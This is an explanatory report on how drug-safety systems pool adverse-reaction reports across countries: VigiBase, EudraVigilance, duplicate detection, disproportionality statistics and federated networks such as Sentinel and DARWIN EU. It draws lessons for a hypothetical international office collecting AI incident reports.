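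China sends many reports to VigiBase, though apparently fewer than it used to. Романов, Байдикова and colleagues (2026), in *Глобальный фармаконадзор* ("Global pharmacovigilance"), ranked the largest contributors in three periods. China supplied 7.4% of reports in 2017–2019 and 8.3% in 2020–2022, and the latter works out at about a million reports. In 2023–2025 it was no longer in the top three. Saudi Arabia came third with 3.9%, so China can have supplied at most about 400,000 reports. China's own monitoring network receives more than two million reports a year, so most evidently do not reach VigiBase, or do not reach it quickly.

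Romanov and colleagues give no reason for the drop. China's 2021 data laws could have caused it, and the timing roughly fits, but so could a technical backlog or a change in selection. The laws did not stop China from contributing about a million reports in the years around their adoption.

Russia also takes part, though it was not among the top three in any period. India's share is at most 4.1%, the figure for its whole region, which has about a quarter of the world's people. India's national programme has entered reports through VigiFlow, software that Uppsala supplies to national centres. The standard record has 49 fields, according to Романов and colleagues, but a count of reports does not show how many fields a country fills in, so it is unclear whether China, Russia and India send records as detailed as Europe's or only the minimum.

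### Who may read the reports

A country may be more willing to share a detailed record if it knows that not everyone will see all of it. EMA's access policy gives different groups of readers different levels of access, and its rules on what each group may do with the data have become stricter.

| Reader | Access to EudraVigilance |
|---|---|
| National authorities in the EEA, EMA and the European Commission | Everything |
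| Companies | Level 2A for routine duties, level 2B for evaluating a possible signal or during a regulator's assessment, level 3 for their own cases |
| Foreign regulators and international organisations | Level 2C, a limited set of fields |
| The public | Level 1, a restricted set of fields |

Under an earlier version of EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data for medicinal products*, the public saw a local report number instead of the case's worldwide identifier. This made it harder to identify a patient by matching the public record to a fuller copy elsewhere. It presumably also made it harder for outside researchers to notice that two databases held the same case.

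Access levels control who can read reports in EudraVigilance, but companies also hold copies and have their own duties to regulators abroad. In December 2022 EMA wrote to companies' safety officers because unredacted narratives about European patients had appeared on US government websites. *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022) reminded them of the confidentiality terms they had signed. EMA now asks companies that must pass on EudraVigilance reports to use only the level 2A version. An AI developer operating in forty countries would be in the same position. Even if an international office protected a report, the developer might have to file a fuller version with a regulator that publishes it.

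Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had full access to EudraVigilance as part of the EU network and lost it when the post-Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020. Companies then had to report directly to the MHRA, including serious reactions that occurred abroad, which restored part of the lost information. EU regulators can all see the same information simultaneously, according to EMA's data protection notice, but the MHRA no longer has that access. If a Spanish doctor reports a reaction to the Spanish authority, the MHRA may now have to wait for a company's report or find a shorter version in VigiBase.

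Britain stayed in the WHO programme, and in 2020–2022 it was VigiBase's third-largest contributor, with 6.6% of reports. It is hard to tell whether Britain now spots problems later than it would have inside the EU, because it lost access just as it was starting mass vaccination against COVID-19, which made any before-and-after comparison unreliable. The case suggests that a global pool of less detailed records can serve as a fallback when a closer arrangement ends for political reasons.

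### Spotting duplicates without names

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre can easily receive the same case several times. A hospital might tell the national authority, the patient's daughter might tell the company, and a doctor might describe the case in a journal that many companies scan for reactions to their products. EMA prevents some of these duplicates by running one literature search on companies' behalf, a service that created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years. To find other duplicates, the Centre uses vigiMatch, a program that compares pairs of reports and scores how likely they are to describe the same event.

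An older version of vigiMatch compared patients' initials along with other fields. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues describe a new version that does not use initials, because VigiBase no longer holds them. It relies instead on the principle that agreement on a rare value is better evidence that two reports are duplicates than agreement on a common one.

Suppose, to simplify, that two reports of the same case agree about a given drug 90% of the time. Paracetamol appears in about 2.4% of recent VigiBase reports, so if one report mentions it, an unrelated report has a 2.4% chance of mentioning it too. The score for agreeing is the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities:

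log₂(0.90 / 0.024) ≈ 5.2

For a drug that appears in one report in 10,000, the same sum gives

log₂(0.90 / 0.0001) ≈ 13.1

Mismatches between two reports lower the score, and a missing field leaves it unchanged. Mismatched reactions lower the score less than mismatched drugs, because two people coding the same illness often choose different terms. The new version also compares all the dates in the two reports, including any in the narrative, and uses a trained classifier to weigh the evidence. It can compare about a billion pairs a second.

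To measure precision, the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, a doctor examined 100 flagged pairs for each version. For medicines, 54 of the new version's pairs were duplicates, compared with 41 of the old version's. For vaccines, which have their own classifier, 92 of the new version's pairs were duplicates. The researchers also tested recall, the share of known duplicates that the program finds, on sets that included lists from American, British, Dutch and Spanish organisations. Depending on the set, the new version found 40% to 86% of the drug duplicates, and the old one found 24% to 53%.

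These figures are good for a program that works without names, but they leave the true number of cases uncertain. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* used Uppsala's own flags and excluded 667,322 suspected duplicates from 33.2 million reports, or 2%. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a different method and a later copy of VigiBase, and removed about 7%. Some duplicates are missed because details have been stripped from the records. Barrett and colleagues found that the duplicates confirmed by national centres included pairs that even a human could not recognise using only what VigiBase contains. National centres have fuller files and could find more duplicates before sending their reports, but they cannot see copies of a case that went to another country. Methods for linking records under encryption might help find those copies.

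The old duplicate-detection method made its worst errors in countries that send few reports. It judged rarity by worldwide frequencies, so when two reports named a drug that was common in one African country but rare elsewhere, it counted the match as strong evidence of a duplicate. It also raised the score when both reports came from a country that seldom reports. In one African country it would have cut the number of reports by 30%, from 19,042 to 13,363, yet none of the 15 flagged pairs that a doctor checked was a real duplicate. The new version uses each country's own frequencies and would have left 18,756 reports. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but it suggests that the old method would have discarded many valid reports.

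AI incidents could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Vaccination campaigns give one product to similar people in the same week, so separate reports look alike. A developer can update a model for all its customers overnight. If thirty hospitals then reported a tenfold dosing error with version 4.1 on the same morning, a duplicate-detection program might merge the reports into one, even though they involved thirty different patients. The vaccine result suggests that a separate classifier can handle this if there are enough labelled examples to train it.

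### What the reports leave out

Uppsala measures how complete each report is with a score called vigiGrade. In the version its researchers published in 2014, a report starts with a score of 1, and each missing item cuts the remaining score by a set percentage. Omitting the time between taking the drug and falling ill cuts it by 50%. The cut is 30% each for age, sex, outcome and reason for treatment, and 10% for each less important item.

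Panajotovikj and Mestres found a median completeness score of 0.32 for reports from before 2015 and 0.35 for later ones. A report that lacked only the interval and the reason for treatment would score 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the typical recent report is about that incomplete. Among VigiBase reports not about COVID-19 vaccines, 76.6% give the patient's age, 60.2% the reason for treatment and 5.8% the patient's weight. The best reports have been improving, and the 75th-percentile score reached 0.62 in 2025.

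A missing narrative lowers the score by only a tenth, so a report that doesn't describe what happened can still score 0.9. This small penalty is reasonable for counting reactions, but not for finding out why something went wrong.

Codes can also mislead when nobody checks them against the text. Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2025), in *Severe drug-associated anaphylaxis*, read a random sample of 205 German reports from EudraVigilance whose codes pointed to a severe allergic reaction. They dropped some combinations of codes from their study because those combinations described other illnesses. In about a fifth of the sampled reports they kept, they could not judge whether the drug was responsible. All these reports came from health professionals, so reports from the general public may well be harder to judge.

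Most adverse drug reactions never reach any database. A 2006 estimate put the share reported at 5–10%. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, think such estimates are probably out of date because reporting has grown and the rules have changed, but there is no agreed newer figure. In hospitals, the usual reasons for not reporting are lack of time and complicated paperwork, according to Swissmedic's *Vigilance News*, which describes a Swiss project that uses language software to find unreported reactions in discharge summaries.

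Under-reporting can change abruptly, which makes it harder to handle. In Germany, Dubrall and colleagues counted 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 and 12.3 in 2018. By November 2017 companies had to forward non-serious reports to EudraVigilance as well as serious ones, and nearly all the growth came from non-serious reports by consumers. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 until 2021, when it fell to 2.5. AI reporting laws are new and still changing, so the first few years of any international count would probably contain several jumps like this one. An office could limit their effect by recording which reporting rules applied to each report and by tracking serious harm separately.

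Reports also take time to arrive. A patient may wait weeks before mentioning a symptom, the company then has 15 days to forward a serious report, and the national centre may review it before passing it on. A delay of a few months is tolerable for most drugs, but it could make a warning about a short-lived AI model useless. In December 2025, EMA began sending automatic notices telling senders whether they are meeting their deadlines, which suggests that reports still arrive late despite the legal limit.

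### Why countries join anyway

Despite these gaps, the pooled reports contribute to regulators' decisions. EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals in 2025, and about 85% of them were based partly on EudraVigilance data, according to EMA. Finding such signals takes a lot of screening. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports that year, and EMA's own staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, drawn from EudraVigilance and other sources such as medical journals.

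Pooling helps most with rare events. Modingam, Faillie and Campillo (2024), in *Serious adverse events reported with benzimidazole derivatives*, searched VigiBase for serious reactions to a family of deworming drugs that health programmes have given out in hundreds of millions of doses. They found 73 reports of seizures worldwide over 24 years, or about three a year. Seizures made up 1.4% of the serious reports on these drugs and 0.6% of those on two other deworming drugs. After adjusting for age, region and other differences, they found that the odds of a seizure report were still nearly twice as high for the benzimidazoles as for the other two drugs, a link that the official product information did not mention. Serious reports on the benzimidazoles came from every inhabited continent, with 38% from Europe and 16% from Africa, so few countries could have noticed the pattern alone.

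It is a reason to investigate but far from proof. One of the drugs, albendazole, also treats tapeworm larvae in the brain, which themselves cause seizures. The larvae cannot be the whole explanation, because seizures were relatively more common among reports on the other drugs in the family. Settling the matter would require knowing why each patient took the drug, but about 40% of VigiBase reports do not give a reason for treatment.

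The exchange is also very favourable for a small country. One of the African countries in Barrett and colleagues' test had 4,363 reports in a database of about 36 million, or about one in every 8,000. In return for a contribution of that size, a national centre can search the full database with Uppsala's analysis software, VigiLyze, and enter its own reports in VigiFlow instead of building its own system. Large contributors gain less from the data, though even the United States supplied only 29.3% of the reports from 2023–2025.

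A new AI incident database would start without such a collection, so its first members would have to send reports before there was much to search. The drug programme's founders did so soon after the thalidomide disaster, with national reporting systems already running. Without a comparable disaster or existing national systems, an AI office might have to attract members with tools first, such as free reporting software and a shared dictionary of models, and let the data accumulate afterwards.

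## What statistical studies show about finding signals in counts

A new AI incident database would be small for years, and the failures most worth catching would first appear in it as only three or four reports each. Drug-safety analysts have long had to judge whether counts that small indicate a real problem. Their main tool is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a product and an event appear together in more reports than expected from the rest of the database. It needs only counts, so several countries could run it together without exporting patient records.

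### From a two-by-two table to a score

Suppose country A has 10,000 reports about AI products of every kind. Of these, 400 mention the model behind the hospital's assistant, 50 describe a tenfold dosing error, and four do both.

| | Tenfold dosing error | Any other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| All other AI products | 46 | 9,554 | 9,600 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

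The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds of a dosing error among the model's reports by the odds among reports on all other products:

ROR = (4 / 396) / (46 / 9,554) ≈ 2.10

An ROR of 1 would mean that dosing errors are no more prominent among this model's reports than elsewhere. Four reports are too few to take 2.10 at face value, so analysts look at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval:

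exp(ln 2.10 − 1.96 × √(1/4 + 1/396 + 1/46 + 1/9,554)) ≈ 0.75

This is below 1, so country A has no statistical flag. Even if it had one, someone would need to review the reports before calling it a signal.

The information component (IC), the measure used for VigiBase, starts from the number of reports to expect if the model and the failure had nothing to do with each other. That number, E, is the model's reports multiplied by the failure's reports and divided by all reports. For country A it is 400 × 50 / 10,000 = 2. If O is the number actually observed, then

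IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and an IC of 1 means about twice as many. The added halves keep scores low when they are based on very few reports. A single report where 0.01 were expected is a hundred times the expected number, but its IC is only about 1.6, which corresponds to roughly three times the expected number.

Two studies of American drug reports, *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* and *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, approximate the bottom of the IC's 95% interval as

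IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

The atropine study counts a pair as a potential signal if the lower bound of its IC is above zero and there are at least three reports. To get the lower bound, the formula subtracts 1.77 from the IC when there are four reports but only 0.94 when there are thirteen. An IC that is flagged in a large database can therefore go unflagged in a small one, which has fewer reports of the pair.

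### Three countries, twelve numbers

Countries B and C have their own databases and have also noticed a few dosing errors with the model.

| | All reports | On the model | Of the failure | Both (O) | Expected (E) | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10,000 | 400 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 0.85 | −0.92 |
| Country B | 5,000 | 200 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 1.14 | −0.42 |
| Country C | 8,000 | 300 | 40 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.17 | −0.60 |
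| Sum | 23,000 | 900 | 140 | 13 | 5.5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |

The three countries' data produce a flag only when combined. The combined IC is no higher than country C's, so the flag results from the smaller uncertainty. The manual *Package {pvda}* describes how software can calculate the limits from a gamma distribution instead of the approximation. With this method, the combined lower bound is about 0.28 and the three national lower bounds are still negative.

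Each country had to send only four numbers, although a country that withholds small counts would need another way to contribute a count of four or five. Nobody had to suspect the model beforehand. If national centres sent a monthly table of counts for every model and type of failure, the office could test every combination. It would learn that dosing errors were unusually common with this model, but not why.

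The case for pooling looks weaker with the ROR. The lower bounds are 0.75 for A, 1.06 for B and 1.02 for C. Country B's data would produce a flag without pooling, and so would C's under a rule that accepts three or four reports. Pooling raises the lower bound to 1.43, which is more convincing but might not be the first warning.

### How often the flags are right

Regulators test such rules by running them on real databases and comparing the flags with known reactions. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that a rule flags, and precision is the share of its flags that match known reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) adds speed as a third criterion, because a flag that comes years late is of little use.

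PROTECT, a public-private research project coordinated by EMA, compared 15 rules built on five measures, using data on 220 products from four company databases, one national database and two international ones. No rule was best everywhere. The choice of measure hardly affected the achievable performance, but the choice of thresholds affected it a great deal. The ROR and IC rules give different results for country B mostly because their thresholds differ in strictness.

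*Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) found that, in the European database, a rule requiring an ROR lower bound above 1 and at least three reports caught 40.6% of known reactions, and 11.0% of its flags were correct. Requiring at least five reports lowered sensitivity to 35.6% and raised precision to 15.3%. EMA chose five for most medicines and three for those under additional monitoring, partly because precision falls the longer a product has been on sale. Many AI models would be replaced while still new, so a threshold of three would probably suit them better.

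Even at five reports, about 85 flags in every 100 matched no known reaction. The researchers took their list of known reactions largely from official product information, so some of those flags may have been real reactions that nobody had confirmed yet. But some reactions probably got into the product information because of reports like these, which would make the rules look more accurate than they are. EMA's guideline advises using the scores mainly to compare methods within one database. AI products have no comparable lists of confirmed failures, so a new office could not measure its own precision until investigators had checked many flags by hand.

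A better system can reduce the work considerably. EMA's revised methods, which combined statistics with clinical criteria, cut the number of highlighted drug-event pairs from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. Both signal counts are very small, but the revised methods don't appear to have missed more signals.

### Merged, summed or kept apart

The expected counts in the table above are sums of counts that each country calculated separately, a method called stratification. An office could instead merge all the reports into one large table, as it would with a single database. It could also keep the countries separate and flag a pair when it passes the threshold in any one country, which is called subgroup analysis. In the three-country example, merging gives an expected count of 5.48, almost the same as the 5.5 from stratification.

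Merging countries' reports can create a false signal when the countries differ both in what they use and in what they report. Suppose country X uses the model heavily and reports dosing errors diligently. Of its 10,000 reports, 2,000 concern the model, 500 concern dosing errors and 100 concern both. Country Y also has 10,000 reports, but only 200 concern the model, 50 concern dosing errors and one concerns both. In each country, the number of joint reports is exactly what would be expected, so neither has a signal. But in the merged table, the expected count is 60.5 and the observed count is 101, which gives an IC of 0.73 with a lower bound of 0.41. This false signal comes entirely from country X's habits. Adding the two countries' expected counts instead gives 101, which equals the observed count, so the IC is zero.

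Real reports can be just as unevenly distributed. *BCR::ABL1 Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors During Pregnancy, a Disproportionality Analysis of Vigibase* (Cabannes‐Hamy, Kabirian and colleagues, 2025) compared a group of leukaemia drugs with other cancer drugs. Asia supplied 41.5% of the reports on the leukaemia drugs and 7.0% of those on the other drugs. The researchers treated country as one of the main variables to adjust for.

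Stratification nevertheless brought no real improvement over merging when PROTECT's researchers compared both methods with subgroup analysis. They used two company databases, one national database and two international ones, and split the reports by country or region, age, sex, time period and several other variables. Subgroup analysis beat stratification in all five databases. In the large international databases, it also beat merging on both sensitivity and precision. In smaller databases, it tended to gain precision but lose some sensitivity. Age and country or region were the most promising ways to split the reports.

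The gains were modest. In Candore's chart of different subgroupings, sensitivity ranges only from 35% to 42% and precision from 10% to 14% with a threshold of three reports. The improvements were smaller with a threshold of five. EMA still decided to split EudraVigilance by region. A later American benchmark, *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios in the US* (2023), did not test splitting by country. It found 78 signals when it split reports by age, about a third more than without splitting, and sensitivity and precision both rose. Age also had the best c-statistic, a measure of how well a method separates true signals from false ones, but it was only 0.468, below the 0.5 that guessing would score.

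Signals can be lost when reports are split into small groups. In *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, Noseda, Bonaldo and colleagues (2021) flagged nine classes of reaction when they analysed all the VigiBase reports on these cancer drugs together. Among patients aged 18 to 64, all nine remained and two more appeared, including eye disorders. Only six remained among patients aged 85 and over, and the researchers attributed two of the three losses to small numbers. They also could not assign 38.9% of the reports to an age group because the patient's age was missing. Splitting by country avoids the problem of missing data, since a national centre knows which country its reports came from. It also avoids asking each country for separate counts by age group, which would be smaller and more revealing.

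Analysing by country therefore need not reduce accuracy, and it may improve it when each country has plenty of reports. For rare failures, analysing each country separately would miss cases like the three-country example, so an office should also add the countries' counts together. Both analyses use the same twelve numbers. A central database of full records would give the same results for this calculation, except where only the fuller records could reveal duplicates.

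Testing each country separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If thirty countries each have a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless combination, there is a 53% chance that at least one will. The office would need to treat one country's flag as a reason to look at the others, or require more reports before acting on it.

### Where the counts mislead

Noseda and colleagues explain that disproportionality analysis uses the total number of reports as a substitute for the number of people exposed to a product, because exposure data are lacking. The method can therefore barely detect when a product gets worse in every way at once. Suppose an update doubles every kind of failure in country A, so that the model has 800 reports, eight of them dosing errors. The ratio of observed to expected dosing-error reports would fall slightly, from 2.0 to 1.9.

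Monitoring the total number of reports could catch such a change. EMA's guideline suggests looking for sudden rises, but warns that these also occur when a product gains new users, when the same case is reported more than once or when an unfounded scare gets publicity. It adds that researchers have done little to test how well this kind of monitoring works.

Publicity about a product in general adds reports of all kinds, so it has less effect on disproportionality than on simple counts. Publicity about one particular failure is a bigger problem. If a news story about decimal commas prompted hospitals in country A to report three more old dosing errors, the country's lower bound would rise from −0.92 to 0.21, and it would be flagged even though the model was no worse than before. Pooling reduces random variation but doesn't remove this bias, because a story that spreads worldwide can prompt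 extra reports in every country. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. EMA leaves litigation cases out of the ROR calculation, though its staff still use them when evaluating a signal.

#### When one product dominates

A product's own problems can also be harder to detect when it accounts for too much of the database. Seabroke (2022) examined this for advisers to Britain's medicines regulator in *Impact of COVID-19 vaccine reports on disproportionality analyses for other vaccines*. By February 2022, COVID-19 vaccines accounted for more than 80% of British vaccine reports, and AstraZeneca's alone for 44.6%. Seventeen reports on AstraZeneca's vaccine described thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, in which blood clots form while platelets are low. The syndrome's share of reports was 43.5 times as high for that vaccine as for all the others, but the ratio of observed to expected reports was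 only 2.24.

The second ratio could not have been higher, because the expected count is based on the whole database, including the suspect product's own reports. A product with 44.6% of all reports therefore has a maximum ratio of 1/0.446, or 2.24. The IC calculates its expected count in the same way. If one AI model accounted for 60% of incident reports, it would need at least 22 reports of a failure to be flagged, even if no other product had ever failed that way, compared with three for a model with 4% of reports.

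A product that dominates the reports can also hide signals for other products. When Seabroke removed the COVID-19 vaccines from the data, 60 combinations of another vaccine and an event gained a flag, including some involving menstrual disorders. Reports on the COVID-19 vaccines had made these events look common among vaccines generally. Another 97 combinations lost their flag, and Seabroke judged the overall effect on other vaccines to be small. For the dominant vaccines, she recommended a ratio that leaves the suspect product out of the comparison. The regulator also planned to analyse 2021 separately.

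Drug databases are usually more varied than this, but some drugs still account for a large share of reports. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* describes 1.08 million records covering 1,763 drugs, in which two antibiotics accounted for about 190,000 reports. A few developers supply many of the models behind AI products, so masking is likely to be a greater problem for AI. An international office should probably use the ROR, or another measure that excludes the suspect product from the comparison, alongside the IC.

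Counts can also miss a failure that all products share. According to EMA's guideline, the expected count assumes a diverse set of other products, most of them unrelated to the event. If every language model sometimes drops decimal commas, dosing errors will be equally prominent for all of them and none will get a flag.

#### Cause and version

A flag does not establish that the product caused the harm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes how early analyses linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. An investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration found no increased risk, and neither did later population studies. A flag can appear because patients taking a drug are older or sicker than others, and anyone who tests thousands of combinations of drugs and harms will find some flags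 by chance.

This limit is often less serious for AI, because a tester can usually rerun the model. A failure that depended on a long conversation or an unusual network would be harder to reproduce.

Frequent new versions add to the problem because they divide reports into smaller groups. If the 900 reports on the model in the three-country example were spread evenly over four versions, and the 13 dosing errors nearly evenly, no version would be flagged. But if all 13 errors came from version 4.1, its lower bound would be about 1.9, compared with 0.23 for the four versions together. Reports therefore need to record both the exact version and the model family so that analysts can test each.

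Finally, the IC gives every report the same weight and treats each one as separate evidence. This works badly when a faulty update affects a million people but appears in the database as one report, or when it produces thousands of reports in a day and swamps the other reports. EMA partly addresses this with its list of designated medical events, which are serious, often drug-related conditions that its reviewers examine even without a statistical flag. According to Candore, about 14% of the listed drug-event pairs without a flag matched known reactions, nearly the same as the 15.3% precision of the statistical rule. An AI list might include deaths and break-ins to other organisations' networks. National centres would have to review these reports individually, using the full records.

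## What networks that leave data in place have achieved

Incident reports leave out everyone who used a product without trouble, but health records include them. An insurer that paid for a prescription usually also knows whether the patient later went to hospital, so analysts can work out how often harm occurs, not just how often people report it. With similar records of AI use, country A could spot the update that doubled every kind of failure, which did not show up in the ratios in the previous section. If the model handled a million tasks in both the year before the update and the year after, reported failures would rise from 4 to 8 per 10,000 tasks.

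Health records also reveal far more about a patient than a drug-reaction report does, and the hospitals and insurers that hold them are often unwilling or forbidden to hand them over. The United States, Canada and the EU have each built networks for federated analysis, which lets the records stay where they are.

### How a question reaches the records

Before anyone can query the data, each data holder has to copy its records into a common data model, a fixed set of tables with the same columns everywhere. The values in those tables need standardising too, because one hospital may record a patient's sex as "F" and another as "2", and a program written for the first would fail at the second. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* describes shared coding schemes for medical terms.

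The analysts then write a protocol. To compare strokes among users of two blood thinners, for example, they must decide who counts as a new user, which diagnosis codes count as a stroke, how long to follow each patient and which differences between patients to adjust for. A coordinating centre turns the protocol into a program and sends the same program to every data holder.

In Sentinel, the FDA's network, each data holder runs the program behind its own firewall, and the agency has no direct access to the data, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. The output is reviewed and direct identifiers are removed before it goes back to the centre, according to slides in the Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel*.

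Finally, the centre combines the results. It can add counts together, as in the three-country example. For estimates of risk, it can use meta-analysis, which averages the estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

Averaging results from different groups of patients can hide a disagreement between them. The Sentinel Initiative's *Drug Studies* describes an FDA study of whether proton pump inhibitors, a family of heartburn drugs, made people more likely to go to hospital with COVID-19 than famotidine, another heartburn drug. The risk was 1.55 times as high among commercially insured patients (95% interval 1.11 to 2.18), but 0.83 times as high (0.72 to 0.95) among patients in Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. A standard meta-analysis would give the Medicare result about six times the weight and produce a combined figure of 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03), which looks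 like no clear effect. The FDA instead investigated the conflict. It adjusted for more differences between patients, added later data and found no meaningful increase in either group. The combined figure would have been roughly right, but only because the errors in the two original results happened to offset each other.

### Sentinel

In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build a monitoring system, and the database for that system, Sentinel, came online in 2010. According to the Sentinel Initiative, in October 2025 the database held data on 405.0 million patients with at least one day of both medical and drug coverage, and was still receiving new data on 138.7 million people. Some patients may be counted more than once because they changed insurers.

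The FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies between 2022 and 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The studies contributed to four changes in product labels, and in 17 of them the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. Analyses often take months, compared with several years for fully customised studies. Outsiders may wait much longer for a journal article. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* was published in April 2026, although the analysis of its Sentinel data was finished in August 2023.

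The FDA's review of GLP-1 drugs shows how such a network can follow up incident reports. In July 2023 the agency began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking these drugs, which include semaglutide and treat diabetes and obesity. It used Sentinel to compare people with type 2 diabetes who were starting a GLP-1 drug with similar patients starting two other kinds of diabetes drug. After adjustment, there were 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs, against 1.22 and 1.37 on the others. (One person-year is one person followed for a year.) The FDA weighed this alongside clinical trials and published studies, and in January 2026 it asked for the suicide warning to be removed from three weight-loss products. A database of incident reports could hardly have justified that request, because it doesn't record how many people took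 each drug or for how long.

Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has suspected. A program called TreeScan checks thousands of outcomes at once, and the FDA made it part of routine monitoring after trials in 2022. Most of its alerts have matched what clinical trials had already shown, such as nausea with semaglutide. By the time of the 2025 assessment, two analyses had produced alerts that the FDA formally investigated, and it closed both investigations at an early stage. TreeScan partly answers the objection that somebody must suspect a dropped decimal comma before a federated query can find it. But it can only search outcomes that have a code. An equivalent for AI might flag "dosing error" but would find "dropped decimal comma" only if the common data model had a field for it.

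### Canada and Europe

Harmon, Black and colleagues (2024) explain in *Balancing Privacy and Precision* that Canadian researchers face restrictions on moving patient data even between provinces. The Canadian Network for Observational Drug Effect Studies (CNODES) therefore has seven provincial sites, supported by four teams that work across all of them, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. It answers questions from Health Canada (the federal regulator) and officials who run public drug plans. Around 2015, it covered more than 40 million people in Canada and abroad, according to *Network meta-analysis incorporating randomized controlled trials and non-randomized comparative cohort studies*.

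CNODES already works across national borders. *Characteristics of new users of recent antidiabetic drugs* applied one protocol to records from seven Canadian provinces and the United Kingdom. The network has also adopted Sentinel's tools and data structures, which lets regulators run a single query in both the Canadian and U.S. systems, according to DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System*. CNODES's influence on particular decisions is harder to trace than Sentinel's, because the FDA lists the regulatory outcome beside many completed Sentinel studies.

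It is also uncertain how much accuracy Canada loses by keeping provincial records separate. Harmon and colleagues noted that nobody had tested this with electronic records. They set out to do so for kidney disease, comparing combined provincial results with an analysis of fully pooled records. They expected the two to be similar, but the work was still under way in September 2024.

The EU's network, DARWIN EU, began in 2022 and spans many more legal systems. As of 2026, it has about 40 data partners in 18 European countries, with records on some 250 million patients, and has delivered about 110 studies, according to EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)*. It has recently added American data. In the year to February 2025, the median study took four months, according to Becaris Publishing.

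One early study gave EMA evidence on how doctors were prescribing valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child, to women of childbearing age. *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines in Women* reports that EMA approved the protocol on 28 September 2022 and accepted the results from six databases across Europe on 6 February 2023. EMA counts some of its studies as direct support for a formal regulatory decision and others as background or preparation.

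### The study of 99 million vaccinated people

The Global Vaccine Data Network, a research collaboration, ran the largest international test of the approach. Its study, *COVID-19 vaccines and adverse events of special interest* (Faksova, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), covered 99 million vaccinated people at ten sites in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, New Zealand and Scotland. The researchers looked for 13 conditions in the 42 days after each dose.

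Each site first calculated how many cases to expect if the vaccine had no effect. It multiplied each age and sex group's rate of the condition before the vaccines existed, mostly from 2015 to 2019, by the group's person-years of follow-up after vaccination. The coordinating team then needed only the number of cases at each site and the follow-up time by age and sex. It added these up and divided observed cases by expected cases. The researchers prioritized a result for further study only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 1.5.

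| Condition | Vaccine and dose | Observed / expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) | Moderna, second | 6.10 | 5.52–6.72 |
| Pericarditis (inflamed lining around the heart) | AstraZeneca, third | 6.91 | 3.45–12.36 |
| Clots in the brain's veins | AstraZeneca, first | 3.23 | 2.51–4.09 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (nerve damage) | AstraZeneca, first | 2.49 | 2.15–2.87 |
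| Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis (brain inflammation) | Moderna, first | 3.78 | 1.52–7.78 |

These are high ratios for rare events. The sites recorded 190 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after more than 12 million first doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, compared with an expected 76. That is roughly one extra case per 100,000 doses.

The study confirmed several dangers that regulators already knew about. Denmark and Norway had suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March 2021, after an unusual clotting disorder emerged, and the international results appeared almost three years later. The method can work quickly, though, since comparing observed with expected cases had helped to identify that disorder initially.

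The brain-inflammation result was the most novel of these and also the weakest, resting on seven cases where two were expected. The researchers withheld a site's ratio if it was based on fewer than five cases. With seven cases in total, at most one site could have met that threshold, so readers can't check whether the excess appeared in several countries. Faksova and colleagues recommended caution and reported that a follow-up study was under way in a different population.

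The study also could not establish causes. It could not adjust for patients' earlier illnesses, although some countries vaccinated people with chronic conditions first. COVID-19 itself can cause several of the conditions studied, and the comparison years came mostly before the pandemic. France accounted for about half of the doses of the three main vaccines, so the results do not represent the eight countries evenly. China, Russia and India were not among the sites, so the study provides no evidence that they would let a foreign team's program run on their records.

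### What it costs to leave the data where they are

The Global Vaccine Data Network's COVID-19 project received $10.1 million from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Much of the cost of such work comes before the first study. The FDA announced Sentinel's full-scale operation in 2016, nine years after Congress asked for it. DARWIN EU took less time to become fast, partly because it built on an earlier European programme that had already converted many databases, according to *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)*.

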